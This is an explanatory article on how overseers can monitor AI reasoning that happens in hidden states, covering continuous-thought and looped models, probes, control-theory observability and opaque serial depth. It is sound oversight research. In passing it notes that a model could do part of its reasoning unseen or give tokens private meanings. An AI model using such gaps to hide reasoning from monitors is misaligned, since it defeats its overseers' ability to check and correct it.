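# Overseeing AI reasoning that happens in hidden states instead of words

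## Where latent reasoning happens and what an overseer can see

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal numbers without writing the steps as text. Most widely used AI systems do much of their reasoning in a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before it answers and that a person or a program can read. Researchers have also built models that reason without writing out the steps. This saves time and money, since a written chain can run to thousands of words, but it removes the text that much current oversight relies on.

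An overseer is the person or institution that must judge what a model is doing and can act on that judgment. From here on, governing a model's reasoning means both inferring something about the reasoning and being able to act on that inference. The inference can be narrow, such as whether the model worked out an answer or copied it from a note in its instructions. The action can be as small as holding back one reply or as large as not releasing the model.

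### The forward pass and the chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

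At the top, the model turns the last hidden state into a prediction of the next token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the operation in two lines:

Hₜ = Transformer(e(x₁), …, e(xₜ))

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = softmax(W hₜ)

Here e(x) is the embedding of token x, Hₜ collects the top-layer hidden states of all positions so far, and hₜ is the latest of them. The matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

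A standard transformer can use hidden states from earlier positions, but each layer receives only what lower layers produced. A result that forms near the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a token that the model has written. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text somewhere. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, rests much of its case for reading chains of thought on this fact.

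*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) uses this problem: if John writes 20 pages a day, how long will he need to write 3 books of 400 pages each? A model that has learned to write its steps prints 3\*400=1200, then 1200/20=60, then the answer, 60. Once the model has written 1200, that number enters the first layer as ordinary input, so the model can use all its layers for the division. A monitor, an automated system that reads text or hidden states and scores them for some property, can also read the 1200.

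Written reasoning is still an imperfect record. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write from tasks on which it merely tends to, and a large current model almost certainly doesn't need to write to solve a problem as small as John's. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways reading a chain of thought can fail: the text leaves out what the reader needs, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the text is clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. Latent reasoning is the extreme case of the first failure, where the text leaves out all of the reasoning.

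### Reasoning inside one forward pass

Every language model does some latent reasoning, because every forward pass is a computation in several stages. If aₗ stands for the hidden states after layer l, the update rule is

aₗ = Fₗ(aₗ₋₁), for l = 1, …, L

where Fₗ is the l-th layer and L is the number of layers. Each layer has its own weights, and the designers fix L before training. That puts a ceiling on how many dependent steps fit between one written token and the next, a quantity that *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) turns into a formal measure.

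Suppose the model has to answer John's question at once and prints only "The answer is 60". Different computations could have produced this same text. Lower layers may have formed a representation of 1200, and higher layers may have divided it by 20. Or the model may have found that one book takes 20 days and multiplied by three. If the user had added "I think it's 60", the model might have done no arithmetic.

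There is good evidence that models form intermediate values within a forward pass. Hao and colleagues point to earlier work on two-hop questions (such as "Where was the author of this book born?"), in which researchers recovered the unstated middle term from the hidden states. Researchers usually measure how far a model can get this way by preventing it from writing out its reasoning and testing its accuracy. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output constraints to stop each model from producing any reasoning before its answer.

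Small models lose much of their accuracy when they don't write out their steps. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored 42.9% on GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, when it wrote out its steps and 16.5% when it answered directly. It scored 16.4% when given blank "pause" tokens before the answer, which add computation but carry no intermediate results forward.

### Continuous-thought models

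A continuous-thought model gets around the ceiling by feeding a hidden state back to itself in place of a word. Hao and colleagues call their version Coconut. After the question comes a marker that opens the latent stretch. From there the model takes its top-layer hidden state at the latest position, skips the step that would turn it into a token, and uses the vector directly as the next input. In the notation of SIM-CoT, a later method described below, the rule is

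zₖ = H(U, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁), for k = 1, …, K

where U is the embedded question, H returns the top-layer hidden state at the last position, and each zₖ is one continuous thought. After K thoughts a second marker closes the stretch and the model goes back to producing words. A result from the top of the stack can now return to the bottom without anyone having written it down.

Such a model does not learn to use its thoughts from questions and answers alone. When Hao and colleagues tried that, accuracy on GSM8k was 14.4%, slightly below the model that had no thoughts. They therefore start from written solutions and replace the steps in stages. At stage k, two thoughts replace each of the first k written steps. For John's problem, the model first learns to write both equations. At the next stage, two vectors replace 3\*400=1200, and the model must still write 1200/20=60 after them. Training penalizes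 errors only in the remaining text, so the vectors don't have to encode the missing equation itself. They have to hold whatever helps predict what comes next, and 1200 is an obvious candidate. By the last stage, the model uses six vectors and writes only the answer.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame Coconut's remaining shortfall on forgetting between stages, and they train in a single stage instead. One model plays two parts. As teacher it reads the question and the written steps and then produces the answer. As student it reads the question, generates six continuous thoughts and produces the answer. (A small extra network transforms each thought before it goes back in.) The training penalty has three terms:

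loss = α · teacher loss + β · student loss + γ · distance

The distance term measures how far the student's hidden states are from the teacher's at every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer appears. Training moves the student's states towards the teacher's. Without this term, accuracy on GPT-2 dropped from 43.7% to 24.5%.

Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the teacher's material. In John's case, the teacher is given 3\*400=1200 and has to do the division itself. If it were also given 1200/20=60, it could copy the 60, and its hidden states at the colon would then hold little worth passing on. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy to 31.7%. For an overseer, the main feature of CODI is that it supervises the end state and assigns no meaning to individual thoughts, although Shen and colleagues could often decode intermediate results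 from them.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, assign the meanings. They had found that Coconut became unstable as they added thoughts, and that at five it collapsed to 12.5% accuracy. In the collapsed model the vectors had grown nearly alike and held mostly numbers, with the operators almost gone, as if one knew that John's problem involved 3, 400 and 20 but had lost track of what to multiply and what to divide. Their remedy is a second network, a decoder, which receives one thought zₖ and must write out the k-th step sₖ:

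loss = λ₁ · Σₖ −log p(sₖ | zₖ) + λ₂ · answer loss

During training, the decoder has to produce 3\*400=1200 from the hidden state z₁ and 1200/20=60 from z₂. Its errors feed back into the main model and shape the latent thoughts. After training, the model runs without the decoder and needs no extra computation. An overseer who keeps a copy of the decoder has a verbalizer, a method that translates hidden states into text, made for that model.

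Each row of the table shows one base model's accuracy on GSM8k, in per cent, when it answers directly, uses latent steps, or uses written steps. The figures can be properly compared only within a row, because each group trained its own baselines.

| Source | Latent method | Base model | Direct answer | Latent steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Coconut | GPT-2 | 16.5 | 34.1 | 42.9 |
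| Shen and colleagues | CODI | GPT-2 | 19.1 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | CODI | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Wei and colleagues | SIM-CoT on Coconut | GPT-2 | 19.1 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Wei and colleagues | SIM-CoT on CODI | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | SIM-CoT on CODI | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Latent steps recover most of the performance that models lose when they answer directly instead of writing out steps. They beat written steps only on GPT-2, the smallest and oldest model here. In the runs by Wei and colleagues, they trail written steps by more at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion. These research models are far smaller than commercial systems.

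A model that has continuous thoughts may also do its reasoning elsewhere. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, Hao and colleagues report 97.0% for Coconut against 77.5% with written steps, and they attribute the lead to the thoughts searching several paths at once. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) retrained Coconut and CODI and then ended the latent reasoning early. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts at all, and models with the same training did about as well answering directly. The gain seems to come from the training, and any reasoning the puzzles require must fit into the ordinary forward passes. On the arithmetic problems, the models did need at least some of their thoughts.

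### Recurrent-depth models

The third place for unwritten reasoning is a loop inside the stack. A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a word. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, known as Huginn-3.5B. It has two opening layers P (the prelude), a core R of four layers, and two closing layers C (the coda):

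e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The state s begins as noise. On every loop, the core receives both the previous state and the embedded question e, which is meant to make the state settle to the same value whatever noise it began from. After r loops, the coda turns the state into probabilities p for the next token. Geiping and colleagues varied r at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many loops it runs. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers act like a stack of 132.

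Coconut adds one new vector to the end of the sequence at each step, whereas a looped transformer revises the hidden states of the whole sequence on each loop. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) sets out the definitions side by side. Huginn is a looped transformer, so an overseer who wants a record of its working would store the state at each position after each loop. That is a lot of data, since the hidden state at a single position is a list of 5,280 numbers, while a token chosen from Huginn's 65,536 possibilities carries at most 16 bits of information.

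In an idealised run of John's problem, early loops would compute 1200 and later ones would turn it into 60. The real Huginn probably would not manage this. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told the model to give only final answers and found that its accuracy on GSM8k stayed below 5% at every setting from 4 to 256 loops. With written steps, it scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking. On easier sums, they also found little sign of an intermediate result forming before the final one. Huginn can loop and write out steps in the same run, and it did best when it did both.

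Looped models are no longer just laboratory demonstrations. In a 2026 article, Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its input through 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which uses 48 layers four times. Some designs combine methods. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a loop to produce all the latent steps in parallel, and one of its variants trains them with a decoder, as SIM-CoT does. Raschka also covers a "full-bandwidth" transformer, which writes words as usual but blends the previous top-layer hidden state into each new input. Its chain of thought stays readable, but the hidden states form a second channel that carries unwritten information forward. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) single out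 scaled-up versions of this design as especially concerning because the unwritten channel can run the length of everything the model reads and writes.

### Three levels of access

How much of this an overseer can examine depends on access. Ordinary users have only the text they are shown, as do most business customers, journalists and, as a rule, regulators. Many of them do not get all the text the model writes. Raschka notes that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' written reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, o1. The developer can still read that reasoning, but when reasoning is latent, there is no fuller text for anyone to read. In Ferreira and colleagues' setup, CODI and SIM-CoT print "The answer is 60" for John's problem, which is also what a model with no reasoning steps prints.

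A middle level of access adds some signals from inside the model, such as the probabilities of candidate tokens, a score from a monitor that the developer runs, the output of a verbalizer, or facts about the design like the number of loops. Outside evaluators who work under an agreement with a developer are the most likely to have these signals, and some companies sell access to token probabilities. The weakness of this level is that recipients depend on the developer to choose and compute the signals, and usually cannot repeat the calculations.

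Full access means access to the weights and every hidden state. Developers have it for their own models, and anyone can have it for a model whose weights are public, such as Huginn. Someone with full access can record all six of CODI's thoughts, run the problem again with 4 books instead of 3, or overwrite one thought partway through and see whether the answer changes. The press has reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, and Raschka observes that outsiders could check this if the weights were open.

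Governing latent reasoning takes both access to a model's internals and the power to act, and an overseer may have only one. A developer normally has both, and can block a reply, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person for review. Korbak and colleagues propose the same responses for a monitor of written reasoning. A university group with downloaded weights may understand a model better than anyone but have no means of stopping its use. A regulator may have the legal power to order a model off the market but be able to see only its text.

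### Probes and error rates

The simplest tool for someone who can see hidden states is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a labelled property from them. In its basic form it multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w are learned from examples with known labels. Ferreira and colleagues get their labels by asking each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that suggests an answer. If the hint makes the model switch to the suggested answer, they label the case positive, meaning that the model relied on the hint. The probe then has to detect this reliance from the hinted run alone. Their probe is somewhat more elaborate than the formula above because it also learns which positions and layers to weigh most.

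The overseer turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and flagging every answer that scores above it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers relied on a hint. If the monitor flags 80 of those 100, its true positive rate is 80%. If it also flags 90 of the other 900, its false positive rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

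AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, so it doesn't reflect how rare positives are. In the example, 90 of the 170 flags are false alarms. If there were 9,000 honest answers instead of 900, the AUROC and both rates would stay the same, but the overseer would have to sort through 900 false alarms to find the same 80 real cases. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the remedy is easy, such as having the model answer again.

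## Whether the hidden state can be recovered from the outputs

An overseer who cannot see a model's hidden states has to infer them from its outputs. Engineers face the same problem when, for example, they need to know the temperature at a spot in a chemical reactor that no sensor reaches. In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, a system is observable if the available measurements are enough to determine its internal state. Rudolf Kalman and others worked out an exact test of this for linear systems in the early 1960s. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists observability among the tools that researchers now apply to language models.

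### Kalman's rank test

The theory starts from two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers that settles everything the system will do next. The matrix A turns each state into the following one. The overseer sees only the output y(t), and the matrix C describes the sensor, that is, which parts of the state show up in the output and in what mixture. The overseer knows A and C and lacks only x. A system is observable if its outputs over time determine its initial state x(0). (If known inputs also push the system around, the overseer can subtract their effect, so they make no difference to the answer.)

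Since x(1) = A x(0) and x(2) = A² x(0), the first n outputs are

y(0) = C x(0)

y(1) = C A x(0)

…

y(n−1) = C Aⁿ⁻¹ x(0)

Stacking the matrices C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix O, and the first n outputs, stacked the same way, equal O x(0). Two initial states produce the same outputs exactly when O turns the difference between them into zero. The system is observable if and only if O has rank n, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese note in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that if a difference between two states does not show in the first n outputs, it never will, so an overseer with a sensor that misses the difference cannot detect it by watching for longer.

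Take a system with two coordinates and A = [[0.9, 0.2], [0, 0.8]], which means

x₁(t+1) = 0.9 x₁(t) + 0.2 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.8 x₂(t)

Suppose the sensor reads the first coordinate, so C = [1, 0]. The rows of O are [1, 0] and [0.9, 0.2]. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. If the readings are 5 and then 6.5, the first coordinate began at 5 and contributes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the second reading. The remaining 2 is 0.2 times the initial second coordinate, so that coordinate began at 10.

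If the sensor reads the second coordinate instead, C = [0, 1]. The rows become [0, 1] and [0, 0.8], which are multiples of each other, so the rank drops to 1. The readings are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on whether the first coordinate started at 5 or at 5,000, because the first coordinate never affects the second.

The system is the same in both cases, so observability depends on both the system and the sensor. Timing can matter too. Dahleh and colleagues give the example of an object that swings back and forth while someone measures its position at regular intervals. Two readings are normally enough to work out its speed. But if the readings are exactly half a period apart, each one only repeats the starting position or its mirror image, and the speed stays unknown.

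### Observable but hard to read

The rank test gives a yes or a no, and real measurements contain noise. Put the sensor back on the first coordinate and replace the 0.2 in A by 0.001. The rows of O are now [1, 0] and [0.9, 0.001], which are still independent, so the system still passes. The overseer recovers the second coordinate from

x₂(0) = (y(1) − 0.9 y(0)) / 0.001

If each reading can be off by 0.01, the difference in the brackets can be off by 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019. Dividing by 0.001 turns that into an error of up to 19, so a true value of 10 could come out anywhere from −9 to 29. With the original 0.2, the same noise would cause an error of at most 0.095.

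Further readings help only to a limited extent. The second coordinate's effect on the first grows for six steps and then fades. Pairing the first reading with the one eight steps later works best but still allows an error of about 5.4.

Engineers measure this weakness with the observability Gramian, which for a fixed number of readings is the matrix OᵀO. It has one eigenvalue for each independent direction of the state, and a small eigenvalue means that changes in that direction barely affect the output. Over two readings, changing 0.2 to 0.001 makes the smaller eigenvalue about 40,000 times smaller. In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) apply related mathematics to Mamba, a family of language models whose layers contain a recurrence like the one above, except that the matrices change with every token. They compute how strongly each token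 influences later states and outputs. In the three models they tested, recent tokens had the most influence, and the influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers. An overseer can use these scores to decide where to look, but not to reconstruct a state.

An overseer may also try only to identify which of two known processes produced the output, without recovering the state. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, analyse this problem for stable linear systems with Gaussian noise. For example, one number might become 0.9 times its old value plus some noise at each step, while another becomes −0.9 times its old value plus the same kind of noise. Over a long run, both take the same values equally often, so an overseer can't tell them apart from a single reading but can from the sequence, because the first drifts slowly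 while the second keeps changing sign.

Akrout and Wilson prove that the chance of confusing two such systems falls exponentially with the number of readings. The rate depends on

δ² = E‖P(A₁ − A₂)x‖²

where A₁ is the system that produced the data, A₂ is its rival, and P keeps only the visible coordinates. In words, δ² is the average squared gap between the predictions of the two systems. For the pair above it is 17 times the variance of the noise, so a handful of readings would do. If two systems give whole sequences with the same probabilities, no number of readings is enough. Akrout and Wilson developed the theory to explain how a program can separate correct answers from made-up ones by following the word embeddings through a single response.

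### Past states and present states

An overseer needs a system's past state to explain what it did, but only its current state to predict what it will do next. The current state can be easier to recover. A system is reconstructible if its past outputs determine its current state.

A system can be reconstructible without being observable if it loses information about its earlier states. In a version of the example where the first coordinate always becomes zero after one step and the sensor reads the second, the overseer can never learn the first coordinate's starting value, so the system isn't observable. But the overseer knows that this coordinate is zero from the first step onwards, so the system is reconstructible. Dahleh and colleagues give the general condition for systems that move in steps: Aⁿ must send to zero every direction of the state that O sends to zero. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced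 Control Systems*, attributes the difference between the two properties to the fact that several pasts can lead to the same future. This fairly describes a language model that drops old text from its input.

### Models that feed back only words

Language models are not linear, so Kalman's test does not apply to them directly. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, extended it to nonlinear systems. Their method calculates how the output and each of its successive rates of change respond to a small change in the state. If these responses cover n independent directions at every state, an observer can tell neighbouring states apart. For linear systems, the condition reduces to Kalman's.

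Their condition requires smooth functions, and choosing a word is not smooth. A small change in the scores has no effect at all until a different token comes out on top. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, therefore go back to the definitions. They revised the work the following year as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025). They write a language model as

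x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)

u(t) = π(y(t))

y(t) = φ(x(t))

The state x(t) is the context window, which holds the last c tokens. The matrix A shifts the window by one place and drops the oldest token, and b puts the new token u(t) in the free place. The function φ is the entire network. It turns the window into an output vector y(t), and π turns that vector into a word. A user sees the words u(t) but not the vectors y(t).

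Their Theorem 1 covers every model of this form with deterministic φ and π. After t steps, an observer can reconstruct the latest t tokens of the state, and after c steps, the whole state. This is because each token the model emits goes straight into the window, so the last t places hold the last t emitted tokens after t steps, and emitted tokens fill the whole window after c steps.

Suppose a model has a window of only four tokens, each word counts as one token, and the model prints "The answer is 60". Someone who never saw the question then knows that the window contains exactly those four words. They can't tell what the question was, because many questions lead to that answer and the question is no longer in the window. The system is therefore reconstructible but not observable. If the overseer also has the prompt, there is nothing left to recover, and the model is observable too.

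Theorem 1 does little to help an overseer who reads chains of thought, because its "state" is the text. Liu and colleagues call the window "just a copy of the data" and think the network's activations better deserve to be called a mental state. The proof also uses no property of φ, so it holds both for a network that calculates John's 60 days and for one that copies the 60 from a hint. An overseer therefore cannot tell from the recovered window which of the two happened.

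The theorem does help an overseer who has the weights. In an ordinary transformer, the text determines all the hidden states, so the overseer can recompute them by running the network again on the complete text. Someone who has only the text cannot do this, even if they know the state in the sense of Theorem 1.

### Models that feed back a vector

Suppose that the model puts a vector into its window instead of a word. Liu and colleagues take the simplest case, a linear projection of the output vector:

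u(t) = K y(t)

They prove in Theorem 2 (Theorem 3 in the main text of the 2025 version) that the model is neither observable nor reconstructible for some matrix K and network φ.

A very small model shows why. Its window holds a single number, and every permitted prompt lies between −1 and 1. The network and the projection together halve the number at each step, so it never leaves that range. The screen shows the same word for every number in the range. One run starts at 0.8 and continues to 0.4 and 0.2, while another starts at −0.6 and continues to −0.3 and −0.15. The two runs never meet, so the model retains the information about where it started, but the user sees the same word repeated in both and can't recover the initial number or the current one from any amount of output.

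The general proof has the same two parts. Liu and colleagues choose φ so that the state, wherever it starts, stays inside a bounded region that contains every possible prompt. They then choose a readout that is constant over this region. They add that an observer cannot even recover the state's "meaning", their term for the class of all inputs that the network maps to the same output vector.

The proof uses the symbol π for both the vector fed back into the window and the displayed word, but the argument works only if these are separate. If the constant word were fed back instead of a separate vector, the window would soon contain only copies of that word, and the observer would know the state exactly.

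Continuous-thought models such as Coconut have this separation, because they display nothing while a hidden state is fed back as the next input. The lack of output plays the same role as the constant word in the small example, though the match isn't exact. Coconut feeds the hidden state back unchanged, which is the special case of a projection that alters nothing, but CODI transforms its thoughts with a small network that need not be linear. Both models also go back to producing words after a few thoughts, and those words can depend on the thoughts. Liu and colleagues do not discuss continuous-thought models, so the connection is an inference from the shared feedback rule.

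Theorem 2 proves that models with vector feedback can be unobservable, not that all or even most of them are. If the screen in the small example displayed the number itself, the state would be fully visible even though the feedback rule would be the same. Liu and colleagues designed their network so that its outputs reveal nothing about its state, but in a network trained on arithmetic, the thoughts must affect the answers to be useful. How much the answers reveal about the thoughts has to be tested experimentally for each model.

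A developer may be able to recover a model's hidden states even when an observer who sees only the text cannot. Someone who has the weights and the full prompt of a Coconut run can repeat the run and recover all the thoughts, because nothing in them is random. Huginn starts each computation from random noise, so an exact repeat would also need a record of that noise.

### What Liu and colleagues measured in 2024

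Liu and colleagues also ran tests on GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (2023). They added a hidden slot before the user's text, filled it in different ways, and let the model write up to 100 tokens, always taking the highest-scoring token. They then looked for the largest group of hidden trajectories that produced exactly the same text. In an observable model, every group would contain only one trajectory.

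In the simplest version, the slot held one of 100 tokens, like a one-word instruction from the provider that the user cannot see. Another version filled it with the average of ten random tokens, a vector that corresponds to no word. The version closest to continuous thought used the slot as a memory. After every step, the slot received a blend of the m highest-scoring tokens from the model's last output. The user knew the slot's initial value but not m, which could be from 1 to 20.

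The table gives the size of the largest group as a share of all the trajectories in the test.

| What the user did not know | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A single hidden token | 35% | 20% |
| A hidden average of ten tokens | 70% | 15% |
| How many tokens the memory blends | 80% | 30% |

Another version, whose memory kept a running average over all earlier steps, was not observable either. Even 100 tokens of identical text therefore do not prove that the hidden states are identical.

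The 80% in the table is less alarming than it looks. In one sample run, GPT-2 repeated the sentence "I am not sure if they can" for every value of m from 3 to 19, and a loop like that would hide almost any difference. The hidden information was a technical setting, not a line of reasoning, and neither model had been trained to use the memory. These results come from old models in an artificial setup and do not give a rate for the continuous-thought models that came later.

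How much the outputs reveal also depends on the question asked. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, Liu and colleagues searched for the prompt that would best tell the tokens apart. It cut the largest group of indistinguishable tokens to about 1%. Control engineers similarly apply inputs to a system to see how it responds. However, this prompt consisted of vectors instead of words, so an ordinary user could not have typed it.

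### Recording the hidden states

An overseer with full access can record the hidden states and does not have to infer them from text. In the notation of the linear example, the sensor now reads the entire state:

y(t) = x(t), so C = I

where I is the identity matrix. The first block of the observability matrix is then I itself, which already has rank n, and the system passes Kalman's test after a single reading. This works for any A and so does not depend on what the system computes. It works for nonlinear systems as well, since a record of the state is a record of the state however the state came about.

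The overseer still has only a long list of numbers. Nobody needs all 4,096 coordinates of a hidden state for their own sake. The overseer wants to know something specific, such as whether the model relied on a hint. Control theory has a weaker property for this purpose, functional observability, which concerns a chosen function of the state:

z(t) = F x(t)

The matrix F picks out the quantity of interest, and z usually has far fewer numbers than x. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, define a system as functionally observable if known inputs and outputs over some finite time determine z(0), whatever the initial state. The condition is

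rank [O; F] = rank O

where [O; F] is the observability matrix with the rows of F added underneath. If the rank doesn't rise, the rows of F are combinations of rows the overseer already has, and the overseer can compute z from the outputs. *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) contains an equivalent condition: any change in the state that the outputs miss must also leave z unchanged. When F is the identity, z is the whole state, and the condition becomes Kalman's.

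In the earlier two-coordinate system, with its sensor on the second coordinate, O had rank 1. If the second coordinate represents how strongly a model relies on a hint, then F = [0, 1], and adding this row to O leaves the rank at 1. The overseer can therefore read the reliance exactly, even though it cannot recover the full state. If the first coordinate represented the reliance instead, F would be [1, 0], the rank would rise to 2, and the overseer could not read it. The sum of the two coordinates, F = [1, 1], also raises the rank to 2, so the overseer cannot read that either.

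With a complete log, O has full rank and adding F cannot raise it, so every linear property of the state passes the test. Researchers still need to know F. An engineer usually does, because the designers of a reactor know which variable is the temperature. But nobody knows in advance which combination of 4,096 numbers represents reliance on a hint, or whether any linear combination does. Researchers have to look for one by training probes, which serve much the same purpose as the observers and Kalman filters engineers use to estimate a state. The property must also leave a usable trace in the numbers. Ferreira and colleagues define reliance on a hint by comparing two runs, and the states recorded in one run may show it clearly, or as faintly as the 0.001 in the earlier example.

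Some properties do not depend on the state, and no log can reveal them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest reply is to report the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it does not. If the model's reply depends only on the question, the model behaves the same way in both cases. To be honest in both, it would have to report the conclusion and decline with probability at least 1 − ε each, which is impossible for any ε below one half because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

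Mason and Anand use this result, together with another about supervisors who lack the resources to check every answer, to argue that overseers need more than text. They add that latent reasoning doesn't solve the problem as long as the overseer sees only the reply. Their argument also applies to the hidden states themselves. A model that works from the question alone has the same hidden states in both worlds, so even a perfect record of them would not tell the overseer whether Dr. Yamamoto's study exists. In practice the training data would probably differ between the two worlds and might leave a trace in the weights, but the theorem doesn't cover this. Because an answer's truth depends partly on the world, the model's state can at most reveal whether the model has grounds for the answer.

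On that narrower question, Mason and Anand found that token probabilities help. They tested four families of models on a mixture of common facts, odd but true facts, plausible inventions and questions nobody could answer. The models' stated confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, because they expressed the most confidence in their inventions. Judges that combined several features of the text never exceeded 0.70. The entropy of the token probabilities, which measures how evenly the model distributes probability over possible next words, reached 0.757. In control terms, giving the overseer these probabilities adds rows to C. The improvement is modest, but it requires only the middle level of access, without any log of hidden states.

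### How much a word and a hidden state can carry

A word of text can carry far less information than a hidden state. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can carry up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 such words. If every pattern of those bits could occur and each made a difference, no text shorter than that could identify which one the model had been in.

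Both figures are upper limits and don't measure how much information a model uses. A GPT-2 token can take 50,257 values, so one token could in principle have distinguished all 100 hidden tokens in the test by Liu and colleagues. In the worst case, 35 of them still looked alike after 100 tokens of text. Hidden states also carry less than their limit, because many possible vectors never occur in a real run, and many that differ slightly have the same effect on what the model does next. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found on logic puzzles that a model can make almost no use of its vectors, although each can hold thousands of bits.

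For a model with 32 layers of this width, a full log storing one hidden state per layer for each token of a 1,000-token reply would take about 260 megabytes, while the reply itself fits in about two kilobytes.

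## How much reasoning can go unwritten

An overseer who has no log of hidden states, or can't yet read one, can still ask how much reasoning the hidden states could hold. The design of a standard transformer limits the amount, because a result can return from the last layer to the first only as written text.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

Korbak and colleagues put the argument in terms of working memory, a place to store an intermediate result and retrieve it later. Suppose a 40-layer model forms the number 1200 in layer 30 while it reads John's problem. Layers 31 to 40 can use that number, at the same position or at later ones, but layers 1 to 30 can't use it at any position unless the model writes it down. An unwritten chain of dependent steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the prompt is.

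Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can, by default, understand what it writes there. The second claim depends on how models are trained. Models learn language by predicting human text, so they tend to use words as people do, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving tokens private meanings. Their argument also doesn't show that all the relevant reasoning appears in the text. A model could write out the harmless part of a hard problem and do the rest in its hidden states, provided the rest is short enough.

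To apply this, an overseer has to know how long "long" is.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, because a layer is not a precisely defined unit. Designers disagree about whether a normalization step counts as a separate layer, and an attention step involves more operations that must run in sequence than a single multiplication does. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, uses a stricter measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require.

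Their measure treats a network as a circuit built from small operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so depth counts only steps that have to wait for one another. For a network that computes a function f and has S parameters,

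Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

where C ranges over all circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in S. The minimum is there because the same function can be computed in needlessly roundabout ways. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, which could replace almost any computation with very little depth.

Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one point marked as interpretable and the next, anywhere in a model's run. The model's input and final output are always marked. In an ordinary chain of thought, every token is marked too, so the count restarts at each token and a longer chain adds almost nothing to the opaque serial depth.

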